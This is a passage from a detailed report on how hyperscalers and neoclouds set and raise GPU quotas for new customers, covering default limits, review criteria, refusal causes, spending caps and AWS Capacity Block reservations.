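Ten machines need quota for two extra, but a single machine needs twice its own quota because 1.2 rounds up to 2. Serving a model from one T4 machine with 4 vCPUs would therefore take a quota of 8 vCPUs, unless Microsoft exempts that size, so a small customer who requests only 4 may not have enough.

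**Google's Cloud Run** is the clearest exception to the zero quotas. It runs a customer's packaged program, starting and stopping copies as demand changes. According to Google Cloud's *GPU support for services*, when a project first deploys a GPU program in a region, it automatically receives quota for three GPUs of the type it uses. Customers can choose the L4, with 24 gigabytes of memory, or the RTX PRO 6000, with 96.

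In August 2026 Google offered the RTX PRO 6000 in four regions and the L4 in five, not counting one that was open by invitation only. At three GPUs of each type per region, a single project could in theory run 12 RTX PRO 6000s and 15 L4s without asking for more, though the limits on capacity and payment would still apply.

These GPUs are much less useful for large-scale training than you might expect from the total, because each copy of a program gets only one. Google recommends the service for running models and for tasks such as video processing. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 48 billion parameters would fill the larger GPU's memory, but many useful open models are small enough to run on it.

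The automatic quota applies only when the customer turns off "zonal redundancy", an option under which Google keeps spare GPUs ready in other zones. This option is on by default for new services, so a customer who doesn't change it may lack quota.

That can't explain the case in *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026). More than 50 hours after upgrading from the trial in January, the customer still had an L4 quota of zero in all five regions, both with and without redundancy. Google's website marked the quotas as not adjustable, so the customer couldn't request an increase. Billing support had advised waiting for automatic activation. Google may hold back the quota on some newly upgraded accounts, or it may have changed the process between January and August. Either way, a new customer can't rely on getting three GPUs on the first day.

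Microsoft has a similar service, Azure Container Apps, with A100s in eight regions and T4s in more. *Using serverless GPUs in Azure Container Apps* contradicts itself on quota. One note says customers must request it, but another says pay-as-you-go and Enterprise Agreement customers have A100 and T4 quota by default. The second note is more specific about who qualifies, and the first may be left over from an earlier rule.

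Microsoft doesn't publish the number of GPUs in that default. It says that Container Apps defaults in general depend on the subscription's age and type and on how much the customer uses the service, so a new customer may get fewer A100s than an established one, or none.

The table below lists the starting quota for each service and account type.

| Service or account | What the quota counts | GPUs available by default | Evidence |
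|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, ordinary machines | vCPUs per machine group, account and region | None, on demand or spot | Official lists |
| AWS SageMaker AI | Machines per type and use | None in the GPU examples found; AWS sets each type separately | Official list and third-party copy |
| Google Cloud, ordinary machines | GPUs per model and region, plus a global total | Probably none | No official number; user report of zero |
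| Google Cloud Run | GPUs per type, project and region | 3 L4s and 3 RTX PRO 6000s, where offered | Official page; one user report of zero |
| Google Cloud free trial | Not applicable | None on virtual machines, and no increases | Official rule |
| Azure pay-as-you-go, ordinary machines | vCPUs per machine family and per region | Probably none | Official list with exceptions; forum replies |
| Azure Machine Learning | vCPUs, separate from ordinary machines | None in 2024; possibly none in 2026 | Official pages with different wording |
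| Azure Container Apps, pay-as-you-go | GPUs per type and environment | Some A100s and T4s, number unpublished | Official page that contradicts itself |
| Azure free trial or student | As for pay-as-you-go | Probably none on ordinary machines, and no increases | Official rule on increases |
| Azure startup programme | As for pay-as-you-go | None | Moderator's reply to one customer |

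## What decides whether a hyperscaler grants more?

As far as outsiders can tell, the account's history and the supply of GPUs in the chosen region matter most. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud each disclose some of the factors they consider, but none publishes a threshold that a new customer could check before making a request. The customer's stated purpose can also count when a person reviews the request.

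### From the form to a decision

To request a higher quota at AWS, a customer picks the quota, enters a new value and submits the form. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, smaller increases usually get automatic approval. Larger ones go to AWS Support, which can approve, deny or partially approve them. AWS doesn't say how small an increase must be for automatic approval, or whether a first GPU qualifies. The published steps don't include stating a purpose, so reviewers have to ask the customer if they want to know it.

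AWS also offers a tool that requests increases automatically when a customer is close to using up a quota. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*, the software may apply stricter criteria than human reviewers and gives no detailed reasons for a refusal. Human reviewers can consider context and "account-specific factors", and may approve an increase that the software refused. The tool responds to the share of a quota in use, so it probably can't help a customer whose GPU quota is zero.

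A customer whose request is denied can in effect appeal by contacting AWS Support. Rebelo, an amateur learning 3D modelling, appealed publicly in *Quota increase appeal* in about August 2025. Rebelo's quota for the desired machine was zero. A reply on AWS's forum recommended explaining what the work was, why it needed that machine, and how long and how often Rebelo would use it. Rebelo didn't report the outcome.

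Azure customers also enter a new limit on a website, and Microsoft usually answers within a few minutes. If it refuses, the customer can open a support request, which goes to an engineer. SkyPilot's *Requesting Quota Increase*, a guide for users of a tool that runs AI jobs on several clouds, says most GPU requests on Azure still need that support request. When Microsoft approves more quota for a machine family, it automatically raises the regional total too.

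Microsoft lists the error codes that a customer's software may receive after a refusal. Three mean that the quota or machine is unavailable in that location, either in general, for the customer's type of subscription or for the particular subscription. Another means only that Microsoft can't raise the quota. No code refers to a poor payment history or an unconvincing purpose. Microsoft also says that asking for 10 to 20% more at a time improves the chances of approval, but a customer starting from zero can't follow that advice.

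Some Azure subscriptions can't use certain machines in certain regions even with enough quota. Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* tells these customers to request access and says engineers review each request by hand, with no promised response time. Microsoft's *Azure region access request process* says the engineers "validate the claims made in the request" and may contact the customer for more details. The document doesn't specify which claims they check or how.

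Google Cloud uses software to decide most requests. It names two criteria, the availability of resources and how long the customer has used its services. It keeps the others secret, partly to stop customers from manipulating the process. Some requests go to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider the customer's circumstances. Google may ask for payment in advance, which it credits against later charges. Customers don't need a paid support plan to make a request.

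Some Google customers can't submit a request on the website because it won't accept any value above their current quota. It refers them to Google's sales team instead.

### The published criteria

AWS says new or little-used accounts may have quotas below the published defaults. This can't reduce a GPU quota that is already zero, but it shows that AWS adjusts quotas to an account's history. *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026), on AWS's website for startups, gives "Insufficient usage history or excessive increase" as the cause of a denial. It is a ready-made prompt for an AI assistant, not AWS policy, but it agrees with AWS's official wording. Jamison also says startups' requests fail because they miscount vCPUs or pick the wrong quota, so some refusals may have nothing to do with the customer's record.

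Google Cloud's *How to request more project quota* adds "previous abuse penalties" to the factors Google considers when it allocates resources. The page covers how many projects a customer can create, and Google Cloud tells customers not to use the project quota form for GPUs. But the sentence about penalties refers to resources in general, so past penalties probably count against GPU requests too. Google's Trust & Safety team handles the form, which suggests that Google limits projects partly to prevent abuse.

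Google's support staff have named more criteria than its current documentation does. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a thread started by Klyanchin (2020), a Google employee listed a long billing history, usage history, business needs and "proper justification" among the factors.

| Criterion | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age or use of the account | Named | Not named in the official process | Named |
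| Payment history | Not named | Not named | Named by staff in 2020 |
| Stated purpose | Human reviewers can consider context | Engineers may ask | Human reviewers can consider circumstances |
| Regional supply | Not named in the official process | Named in refusal codes | Named |
| Main thing left unpublished | Size at which human review begins | How Microsoft ranks competing requests | Remaining criteria and their weights |

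### What refused customers report

Like the complaints about account verification, the forum cases below are self-selected. They show what providers sometimes do and what reasons they give, but not how often requests succeed.

In early 2026, a Google customer with a paid account wanted to use T4s, among the older and weaker GPUs on offer. According to *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, the website asked for a new value "between 0 and 0" and said the customer was ineligible "based on your service usage history". Another customer saw the same range that year when requesting a single T4 or L4 to train a Korean speech model. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, this customer reported that Google also automatically rejected a command-line request. The customer expected to use the GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month, for about $35 to $140.

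A customer who already has one GPU can still be refused a second. In mid-2026, a postdoctoral researcher with a Google education grant was using one L4 and asked for another, but Google's software instantly refused the request. In *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant*, the researcher reported that support staff couldn't override the decision and that Sales hadn't replied. The researcher suspected the refusal was due to paying with a grant instead of a card, but Google hadn't confirmed this.

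According to an undated post, the contractor miend wanted only the cheapest GPU for a brief test, and a long billing history hadn't helped. Google's sales staff said they could do nothing because the project was personal and didn't belong to an organisation, and they sent miend to technical support. In the *Quota* thread started by Bigmojr8106, a customer who had just upgraded to a paid account reported getting no answer from Sales. A referral to Sales may therefore not lead to human review of the request.

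A company whose AWS account was about two days old asked for 8 vCPUs in Frankfurt and 8 in Spain, enough for one modest GPU machine in each, to test document-reading models. AWS denied every request and told the company to increase its use gradually to avoid unexpected bills. The company appealed and spoke to customer support, but had heard nothing more when it described the case in an undated post.

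A small firm that had used AWS lightly for years still struggled to get GPU quota in about 2024. It wanted a SageMaker machine with eight A100s. In *How can I get GPU quota?*, the firm's representative reported that requests took days and usually failed, even for a single machine. AWS recommended working with an account manager. The representative also had access to multinationals' accounts and said that these had quota for thousands of GPUs in the same regions.

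In *The best way to use Azure ML?*, Johnson (2025) listed 18 Azure support tickets from a startup with Microsoft sponsorship. The list, posted on 1 April, marks one ticket as approved, one as denied without a reason and one as rejected because of the sponsorship. In three more cases, Johnson said Microsoft had closed or confirmed the request but the new quota hadn't appeared. Those three look more like administrative failures than judgements about the customer.

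Microsoft's forum moderators disagree on the rules for startups. In *Request GPU Startup classification + GPU quota for Azure ML training*, one moderator told Onyango (2026) that a startup subscription needs a special "GPU Startup" tag before GPUs become available. About two weeks later, another moderator said that startup subscriptions were already eligible. The moderator who answered Neely had said they weren't eligible at all.

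### Evidence beyond complaints

None of the three companies publishes an approval rate, and no survey or independent test seems to measure one. Guides written for regular users indicate that refusal isn't the norm. TU Delft, a Dutch university, tells its AWS users that their GPU quota starts at zero but is easy to change, usually in less than one working day. These users aren't typical newcomers, though. AWS contacts the university before approving increases that cost money, so the university apparently vouches for the accounts.

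SkyPilot tells its users to expect a review of a few days and to improve their chances by answering any emails about how they will use the machines. AWS says an increase may take a couple of days, and Jamison says most AWS approvals take between 15 minutes and 48 hours. One of the moderators who answered Onyango quoted two to seven days for Azure. Google gives no standard time for GPU requests, but Klyanchin reported refusals in about ten seconds, too fast for a person to have reviewed the request.

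### Are refusals about credit or scarcity?

A provider may refuse a request because the customer might not pay or because it doesn't have enough GPUs. Small customers with a long payment history are a good test, because a provider worried about credit should trust them with at least a small increase, while one short of GPUs might still refuse. New accounts should also have trouble even when GPUs are plentiful if credit is the concern, whereas scarcity should make the answer depend on the region, GPU model and date.

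The refusals from 2020 support the credit explanation because they came before the generative-AI boom made GPUs scarce. In March 2020, Klyanchin reported that Google's support staff had blamed an "insufficient billing history". In October, Fadugba (2020) reported in *GPU Quota increase keeps getting rejected* that a request for one GPU had been refused because the project had too little usage history.

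The blog post *New startups can’t acquire cloud resources* compares two AWS accounts set up by the same person. The first, opened in 2009, has a long payment history and more quota than its owner needs. The second was new, and getting increases took weeks of requests and assurances that the business could pay. AWS evidently relied on each account's own record. The older account may also have built up its quota when machines were easier to get, so the comparison doesn't rule out scarcity as a reason for the difference.

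Hyperscalers seem to worry more about fraud than about customers who can't pay. Klyanchin made a manual payment to create a billing history and waited 48 hours, but the provider still refused. Paying in advance should reassure a provider that fears an unpaid bill, but it protects less against stolen cards.

Even one cheap GPU carries some risk. The customer training the Korean speech model expected to pay between $35 for 50 hours and $140 for 100 hours, or $0.70 to $1.40 an hour. If someone left that GPU running all month, the bill would be:

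$0.70 × 730 = $511 to $1.40 × 730 = $1,022

A provider could easily absorb one such loss, but a fraudster with many accounts could multiply it. It can therefore make sense for a provider to refuse an unknown customer a first GPU, even if that customer plans to use very little.

Other refusals clearly reflect supply. In *AWS limit increase denied* (2022), a user reported that AWS had refused to raise their GPU quota because of unprecedented demand. *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* (Tim, 2025) describes requests to Microsoft for 10 T4 and A100 GPUs in three US regions, which Microsoft closed within minutes. A moderator blamed shortages of particular machines in particular regions and recommended asking one to three months ahead.

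Hyperscalers also refuse established customers, which credit risk doesn't explain well. Computer Weekly's *Azure customers up in arms over ‘full’ UK South region* quoted an Azure customer who had moved 75% of its staff to virtual desktops and then couldn't get more machines for the rest. Microsoft said the request would fail for lack of capacity. In *Quota Increases*, Sheppard (2024) describes receiving a similar explanation for US East when moving fewer than ten machines to Azure. Both wanted ordinary machines without GPUs, so the shortage in some regions goes beyond AI chips.

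But scarcity alone can't explain who gets the available machines. *Why is VM usage being so heavily restricted* (James, 2026) describes the case of James's employer, which could create ordinary machines in two UK regions through its production subscriptions. James's developer subscription could create almost none in the same regions, and Microsoft blamed high demand. The company's ability to pay was the same in both cases.

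Microsoft has been fairly open about this kind of rationing. Its quota guide says that restrictions on subscriptions "control capacity distribution across subscription tiers" and that enterprise customers face fewer of them. In ZDNet's 2022 article *Azure's capacity limitations are continuing. What can customers do?*, a spokesperson said Microsoft would restrict trials and its own internal workloads first, to leave room for existing customers to grow. In *Issues with GPU VM Quota Increase on Azure Startup Founders Program*, a moderator told Miranda (2025) that existing customers might get priority over new subscriptions where GPUs were in high demand. The moderator who answered Tim said an Enterprise Agreement would probably improve the chances of approval.

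AWS's refusal of the small firm while multinationals had quota for thousands of GPUs fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. The multinationals may have received their quotas years earlier, and quota doesn't show that machines are available today. Credit risk could also explain the refusal, because years of paying small bills don't show that a firm can pay for eight A100s.

Miend's case is a clearer test, because miend had a long billing history, no interrupted payments and would have accepted any type of GPU. If credit decided the outcome, Google should have approved the request. Scarcity could explain the refusal only if Google was short of every type of GPU, which seems unlikely. The sales team's objection to a personal project suggests that Google favours organisations, perhaps because they are likely to spend more. Google may also have judged the project separately from the account,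 as it apparently did with Fadugba, in which case miend's billing history may hardly have counted.

When AWS or Google refuses a new customer's first GPU, limited account history is a more likely reason than a GPU shortage. Supply matters more for larger requests and in crowded Azure regions, where Microsoft gives priority to established customers. AWS reserves some machines for on-demand customers even though it has largely sold out of big commitments through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). More GPUs would probably help existing customers first, and a new account would still have to earn the provider's trust.

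### What a review says about identity

Proof of identity may count for little when Google decides whether to grant a GPU. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, posted no later than November 2025, describes a student developer with a paid Google account who wanted one T4 for a college project. After the website refused, Google asked for a government ID and verified it within minutes. The website then gave the same refusal, and support staff eventually referred the student to Sales.

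A customer who has given the provider little identifying information can build up months of use and paid bills without giving any more. Neither paid bills nor a plausible purpose proves the customer's identity. The purpose shows only that the customer can describe a sensible project, and none of the three companies says that it routinely checks whether the machines later serve that purpose. The published steps for a quota increase don't include asking for an identity document or searching a company register.

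A reviewer may still learn useful details, such as the customer's employer or work email address, and Microsoft's engineers may check some of these when they review access to a region. The sales team is likely to learn more, because it deals mainly with organisations and may want to discuss a contract. For a customer who stays on the self-service route, the main obstacle is the time it takes to build a record.

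## How many GPUs do self-service neoclouds allow at signup?

Some neoclouds let customers rent GPUs on the day they sign up. In May 2026, Nebius let a new account launch up to 32 H100s in one region without a request, though it withholds its newest chips from new customers. Runpod's default spending cap is enough for 18 H100s at November 2026 prices. AWS, by contrast, starts new accounts with a limit of zero.

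### Nebius: 32 H100s but no B200s

Nebius sets a default quota for each GPU model in each region. Nebius' *Quotas in Compute* listed these defaults for on-demand GPUs in May 2026:

| Region | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 32 | 32 | Not offered | Not offered |
| Paris | Not offered | 8 | Not offered | Not offered |
| Kansas City | Not offered | 0 | 0 | Not offered |
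| Middle East | Not offered | Not offered | 0 | Not offered |
| United Kingdom (then a private region) | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered | 0 |

New accounts could also start two L40S GPUs, a smaller model, in Finland. Customers who wanted B200s or B300s on demand had to request quota first, as they would at a hyperscaler.

A customer could run 16 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 H100s. Renting that many from AWS would take four eight-GPU machines with 192 vCPUs each, so the customer would need a quota of 768 vCPUs, while a new AWS account starts with a quota of zero.

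Nebius also limited each account to 12 on-demand GPU machines per region. A customer who rented eight-GPU machines could use the whole Finnish quota of 64 H100s and H200s with eight machines, but one who rented single-GPU machines could get only 12 GPUs. Unlike at AWS, stopped machines also count against the quota, so a customer has to delete a machine to free up its share.

The limit on preemptible machines, which Nebius can take back, was much looser. The May list allowed 128 of them per region, or 1,024 GPUs if each machine had eight, though Nebius is unlikely to have had that many idle. The list set no separate limit for each GPU model, and by then Nebius offered all its types of GPU machine as preemptible, so a customer with no on-demand B200 quota might still have been able to rent B200s this way.

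In October 2026, Nebius started pricing most preemptible GPUs by demand. According to Nebius, these prices can rise above the on-demand rate, and customers who set a higher maximum price can get priority when capacity is tight. A new customer who is allowed to rent hundreds of GPUs may therefore be outbid for them.

### How the defaults rose and fell

Nebius first let self-service customers start up to eight H100s. About nine months after opening self-service signup, it raised the default limit to 16 H100s and added eight H200s in Paris and two L40S GPUs in Finland. Nebius said that most users wanted more GPUs than the default allowed, and that having to request approval slowed them down. It estimated that the higher quotas would speed up access for about 80% of its self-service users.

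In spring 2025, Nebius raised the limit again, to 32 H200s in both Kansas City and Finland (Nebius, 2025). It later offered B200s to anyone with a credit card, and the default limit for B200s in Kansas City reached 32.

Nebius reversed course in Kansas City in late 2025, halving the default quota from 32 H200s to 16 in November and cutting the defaults for both H200s and B200s to zero in December. The December cut applied only to accounts created after 1 December, so older customers kept their quotas.

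A shortage of GPUs explains these cuts better than concern about unpaid bills. In May 2026, Nebius allowed a new customer 32 H200s in Finland but none in Kansas City. It advertised a single price for the H200, so a customer who didn't pay would have cost it the same amount per GPU in either place.

The timing also fits a GPU shortage. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Nebius had warned when it first raised the defaults that it might adjust them to the supply in each region. In 2024, it had described quotas as a way to stop new users from taking up too many resources for testing.

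Nebius gives new customers dozens of expensive GPUs where it has enough of them, so a quota of zero at Nebius probably reflects a shortage. At AWS, limited account history seems to be the main cause.

Nebius advertises more GPU access at signup than its default quotas allow. Its *Self-service AI clusters* says customers can sign up and immediately use H100s, H200s and B200s, with no waitlist. It offers up to 32 H100s and H200s without approval, which matches the May default quotas in Finland. But the default quota for B200s was zero in every region that had them.

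The marketing page may be out of date. It lists the H100 at $2.95 an hour, and Nebius changed its H100 prices in June 2026 and again in October. Its promise of immediate B200s would have been true in autumn 2025, before the December cut.

### Nebius's automatic changes to quotas

Since February 2026, Nebius has reserved the right to reduce quotas that customers leave largely unused for a long time. Nebius says it first emails the customer to explain which quotas it will cut and when. The customer usually has two days to respond, and Nebius cancels the cut if usage rises in that time. The cuts don't affect running machines or take any quota below its default.

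For example, if a customer had obtained a quota of 128 H100s in Finland but used only 20, Nebius could cut the quota to the May default of 32, but no lower. A new customer who had never asked for more than the default would lose nothing.

Nebius says these cuts free up capacity. An unused quota doesn't tie up any machines, but Nebius has to allow for customers suddenly using it. Removing it makes demand easier to predict and may let Nebius approve more requests from other customers.

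By late November 2026, Nebius had also introduced two quota tiers, "default" and "full". New accounts start on the default tier, and Nebius may later move them to the full tier based on their usage history, without notifying the customer. Customers can still request increases to individual quotas. Nebius may have changed the default quotas when it introduced the tiers, so the May figures may no longer apply to new accounts.

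### The first $25

Nebius limits its losses partly through billing. Nebius' *How to pay with a bank card* requires a first payment of $25. At the advertised price of $2.95 an hour, 32 H100s would use that up quickly:

32 × $2.95 = $94.40 an hour

$25 ÷ $94.40 ≈ 0.26 hours, or 16 minutes

After that the balance turns negative, and the customer is using GPUs on credit. Nebius charges the card at the start of the month, or earlier if spending reaches a "billing threshold". If the charge fails, Nebius suspends the account. Until September 2025, it allowed several failed attempts first.

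Nebius' billing threshold depends partly on the customer's payment and usage history, according to *How a billing threshold works*. Nebius doesn't publish the amount. A low threshold for new customers would limit unpaid bills without limiting the number of GPUs. A threshold of $500, for instance, would trigger a charge after a little over five hours of running 32 H100s.

Nebius was much stricter with customers on its free trial, who got $5 of credit and could start only one preemptible machine. It offered the trial only to individuals and refused it to anyone whose card had already activated one. Nebius suspended the trial in July 2026, so new customers must now pay the $25.

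### Runpod: $80 an hour

Runpod's default cap of $80 an hour covers everything an account is running, so the number of GPUs a new customer can rent depends on the price. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the H100 SXM, the version built for servers with fast links between GPUs, at $4.39 an hour in November 2026:

$80 ÷ $4.39 ≈ 18.2, or 18 whole GPUs

The same cap buys more or fewer GPUs of other kinds:

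| GPU and terms | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs within $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | $4.39 | 18 |
| H100 SXM, in a cluster of linked machines | $4.79 | 16 |
| H100 SXM, Community Cloud | from $2.69 | up to 29 |
| H100 PCIe, a plug-in card | $2.89 | 27 |
| H200 | $5.29 | 15 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 10 |
| B300 | $8.99 | 8 |

On Community Cloud, customers rent machines that belong to third parties. Storage also counts towards the cap, which could reduce some of these numbers by one. For example, ten B200s cost $79.90 an hour, which leaves 10 cents an hour for storage under the cap.

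Runpod's cap is the same for every GPU model, so new customers don't need special permission to rent the newest chips. A customer can rent eight B300s on the first day if Runpod has them available. By contrast, Nebius's default limit for B300s was zero in May.

Runpod advertises self-service clusters of up to 64 GPUs, but the hourly spending cap on new accounts is too low to run one that size. At $4.79 an hour each, 64 H100s would cost $306.56 an hour, almost four times the cap.

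A cap in dollars allows fewer GPUs when prices rise. An older price comparison by Saturn Cloud, which sells software for running AI work on rented GPUs, listed Runpod's H100 SXM at $2.69 to $2.99 an hour. At $2.99, a cap of $80 would have covered 26 GPUs. If the cap was already $80 then, the number of GPUs a new customer can rent has since fallen by almost a third.

Runpod customers also need enough credit to run a new machine for at least an hour. The minimum deposit of $10 is therefore enough to start two H100s, and starting all 18 requires about $79. Customers can set up automatic payments to refill the balance, but Runpod attempts these no more than once an hour.

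Runpod raises the cap automatically as an account builds history. Customers who need more sooner can contact support and describe their use case. Runpod says the cap protects customers from unexpected charges if a program runs out of control, which is plausible for a company that takes payment in advance. The cap would also limit how fast someone could spend money from a stolen card.

### What other providers publish

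Vultr and DigitalOcean explain how customers can raise their limits but don't publish how many GPUs a new account can use. Both sell a broader range of cloud services than Nebius or Runpod, so they are neoclouds only in a loose sense.

DigitalOcean lets customers raise their limits by paying in advance. *How to View Resource Limits for Teams*, which the company checked in November 2026, describes five tiers. The first requires no prepayment, and the others require $50, $250, $1,000 and $4,000. The prepayment goes towards future use, and the higher limits can apply immediately. Limits can also rise automatically as the customer pays invoices, or the customer can request an increase and give a reason.

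DigitalOcean accepts money in place of account history, which Google Cloud didn't do for Klyanchin. A customer with $4,000 can reach the top tier without waiting months, and the published steps don't include an identity check. It is unclear how many GPUs that tier allows.

Vultr limits both the number of machines and their total cost. Vultr says its support team reviews every request for an increase by hand and considers the account's reputation, past usage and compliance with the terms of service. The customer also needs a good billing history. The request form asks for the organisation's size and the intended use, and the customer has to sign a statement that the information is accurate.

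Vultr's documented process is therefore stricter than those of the hyperscalers, which approve at least some requests automatically. Vultr's guides to account limits don't specify how much a new account can use before it needs a review, so it's unclear whether the process is stricter in practice.

Crusoe offers only some of its GPUs on demand. Desai's *GPU Quota vs Capacity* lists the L40S and one version of the A100. Customers who want H100s or newer models must negotiate a contract with Crusoe's sales team, even if they have a higher quota. Saturn Cloud, however, classes Crusoe as self-service and lists an on-demand H100 price of $3.90. Crusoe may have changed its terms since, but the "self-service" label doesn't guarantee that a new customer can rent every GPU on the price list.

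Crusoe sets a separate quota for each project on the GPUs it rents on demand. Crusoe's *Viewing Quotas* gives the example of an organisation with three projects and a quota of four H100 machines in each, which can create 12 in total. These numbers are not the defaults for a new account. Crusoe asks customers who want more quota to name their organisation and describe their use case.

Verda, a smaller neocloud, also has quotas and asks customers for a reason when they request an increase. Its request form has buttons for 1.5, 2 or 3 times the current limit. Those buttons would be useless to a customer with a limit of zero, which suggests that Verda's default limits are usually above zero, though such a customer could still type in a number.

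The starting limits at Lambda and Together AI, two other well-known neoclouds, are unclear. Lambda rents machines with one, two, four or eight GPUs, which limits the size of each machine but not how many machines a new account can start.

| Provider | What the limit counts | Default for a new account | How it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | GPUs by model and region, plus machines | 32 H100s and 32 H200s in Finland, 8 H200s in Paris (May 2026) | Request; automatic with usage history |
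| Runpod | Dollars per hour | $80, or 18 H100 SXMs (November 2026) | Automatic with account history; support |
| DigitalOcean | Resources by type, including GPU machines | GPU number not published | Prepayment; payment history; request |
| Vultr | Machines and their cost | Not given in its guides | Manual review |
| Crusoe | GPUs or machines per project | No number given; H100s need a contract | Support for on-demand models |
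| Verda | Resources by type | GPU number not established | Request with a reason |
| Lambda, Together AI | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Account history matters at neoclouds too, but new Nebius and Runpod customers, unlike new AWS customers, can start building up GPU usage on the first day.

### Do neoclouds really take minutes?

Vendors often say that customers get GPUs within minutes at a neocloud but wait days or weeks at a hyperscaler. Saturn Cloud makes nearly the same claim and says waits of several weeks are common at AWS. Its software runs on neoclouds including Nebius and Crusoe, so it has an interest in customers moving there.

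The claim about hyperscalers is partly right, but "weeks" is probably too long for a typical request. Even GMI Cloud, a neocloud that competes with the hyperscalers, says quota reviews take hours to days. The guides from TU Delft and SkyPilot also suggest a wait of days at most, though some new customers wait weeks.

Published times for neoclouds mostly measure how long a machine takes to start. *Lambda Labs Gpu Cloud*, a guide from the AI developer Nous Research, lists a few steps for opening a Lambda account and then a wait of 3 to 15 minutes for the machine. The guide doesn't report how long Lambda takes to accept a new customer or how often it refuses one.

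The best independent evidence comes from SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings, but they measure the quality of GPU clouds more than the speed of signup. For *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) reviewed 84 providers and interviewed more than 140 users. They sent providers the criteria on 6 August 2025 and ended testing on 15 September. Nanos et al. believe many clouds delayed handing over a cluster for weeks while adding or changing services to meet the criteria. Some were installing Slurm, a standard program for scheduling jobs on a cluster, for the first time, and others were fixing critical security flaws.

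These delays show that a company can advertise GPU clusters without having one ready for a demanding customer. An ordinary customer's wait for a single GPU may be different, because the reviewers wanted whole clusters and providers had a reason to delay, with a public rating at stake. The quick tests Nanos and colleagues describe don't measure the wait for a machine, because they time tasks a customer can do only after getting one, such as installing software and downloading a model.

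They also classed some providers as "unavailable". A few of these had sold all their GPUs and had no plans to add more, and some hadn't launched their service, though their marketing implied they had.

In *Nebius*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested the company's self-service Slurm cluster and found it ready to use immediately, with the right software installed and the expected performance. They considered on-demand access one of Nebius's main advantages over CoreWeave, which relies on long reservations. They also reported that new machines for some workloads now start in two to three minutes, down from more than ten. These findings support the claim that Nebius is fast once a customer has access, but the review doesn't include signup times.

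Nebius has since restricted the service tested, its managed Slurm clusters. In March 2026, it limited GPU machines in those clusters to customers who had reserved GPUs. New customers without a reservation could still rent ordinary GPU machines on demand.

The speed advantage is clearest for requests within the default limit. In May 2026, a Nebius customer who wanted eight H100s in Finland didn't need a review, but an AWS customer did. Customers of either company had to submit a request for eight on-demand B200s. Nebius doesn't publish a standard response time, and it said it raised its defaults partly because approvals take time.

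Fast signup also doesn't help if no GPUs are available. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers were keeping the machines they had despite higher prices. Nebius warns that customers may see a "Not enough resources" error when demand in a region exceeds supply, and suggests trying a similar machine or another region. Since April 2026, its website has included a tool that shows customers which GPUs are available before they try to start a machine.

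## What do contracts and advance reservations open up?

Contracts and reservations can give a customer hundreds or thousands of GPUs, while Nebius and Runpod each let a new account start only a few dozen. A provider also learns which company it is dealing with when it signs a long contract, but it may not when a customer pays in full for a short reservation. AWS's Capacity Blocks, which customers can book for as little as a day, are the best-documented case of a large reservation without a negotiated contract.

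### Capacity Blocks: up to 512 GPUs at a time

A Capacity Block reserves GPU machines at AWS between two dates. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, one block can contain up to 64 machines, or 512 GPUs if each machine has eight. A customer can hold several blocks, but the accounts in its organisation can together reserve at most 256 machines (2,048 GPUs) for any one date. AWS doesn't offer blocks of 64 for every machine type in every region. It places the machines close together on a fast network, so a customer can use them all to train one model.

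Blocks last from 1 to 14 days, or a multiple of 7 days up to 182, as AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* explains. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, and some blocks start within half an hour. AWS charges the whole price in advance and doesn't allow cancellations. At the August 2026 rate for US regions, $41.528 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, the upfront prices come to:

| Reservation | GPUs | Upfront price |
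|---|---|---|
| One single-H100 machine, 1 day | 1 | $125 |
| One eight-H100 machine, 1 day | 8 | $997 |
| 64 eight-H100 machines, 1 day | 512 | $63,787 |
| 64 eight-H100 machines, 14 days | 512 | $893,018 |
| 64 eight-H100 machines, 182 days | 512 | $11.6 million |
| 256 eight-H100 machines, 1 day | 2,048 | $255,148 |

AWS also rents out UltraServers, groups of machines with even faster links between them. The largest has 72 B200s and cost $761.90 an hour in August, or about $18,300 a day.

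The block rate for H100s is about 25% below the on-demand price of $55.04, but the customer also pays for idle hours:

$41.528 ÷ $55.04 ≈ 0.75

A customer who would use the machine less than about 75% of the time would therefore pay less on demand, if AWS had granted the quota and had a machine free. AWS may often have no machines free with newer chips. A volunteer expert on its support forum, AWS re:Post, wrote in 2026 that customers can start B200 machines on demand but often get a capacity error, and recommended a Capacity Block as more dependable.

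AWS rations these blocks mostly by price. It offers them first come, first served, and its usual discounts for long commitments don't apply. In a worked example dated March 2025, AWS priced the eight-H100 machine in Ohio at $31.464 an hour. By August 2026 the rate had risen by 32%. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* covered one of the increases, in early 2026, which AWS attributed to the supply and demand it expected that quarter. The Miami Herald reported another later in the year. Established customers have no obvious advantage when buying a block, unlike when AWS reviews a quota request.

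### A separate quota, probably zero

To buy a Capacity Block, a customer chooses a machine type, the number of machines, the duration and a range of dates. AWS lists up to six offers, and the customer picks one, types "confirm" and clicks a button. The steps in AWS's *Find and purchase Capacity Blocks* include no questions about the customer's identity or purpose.

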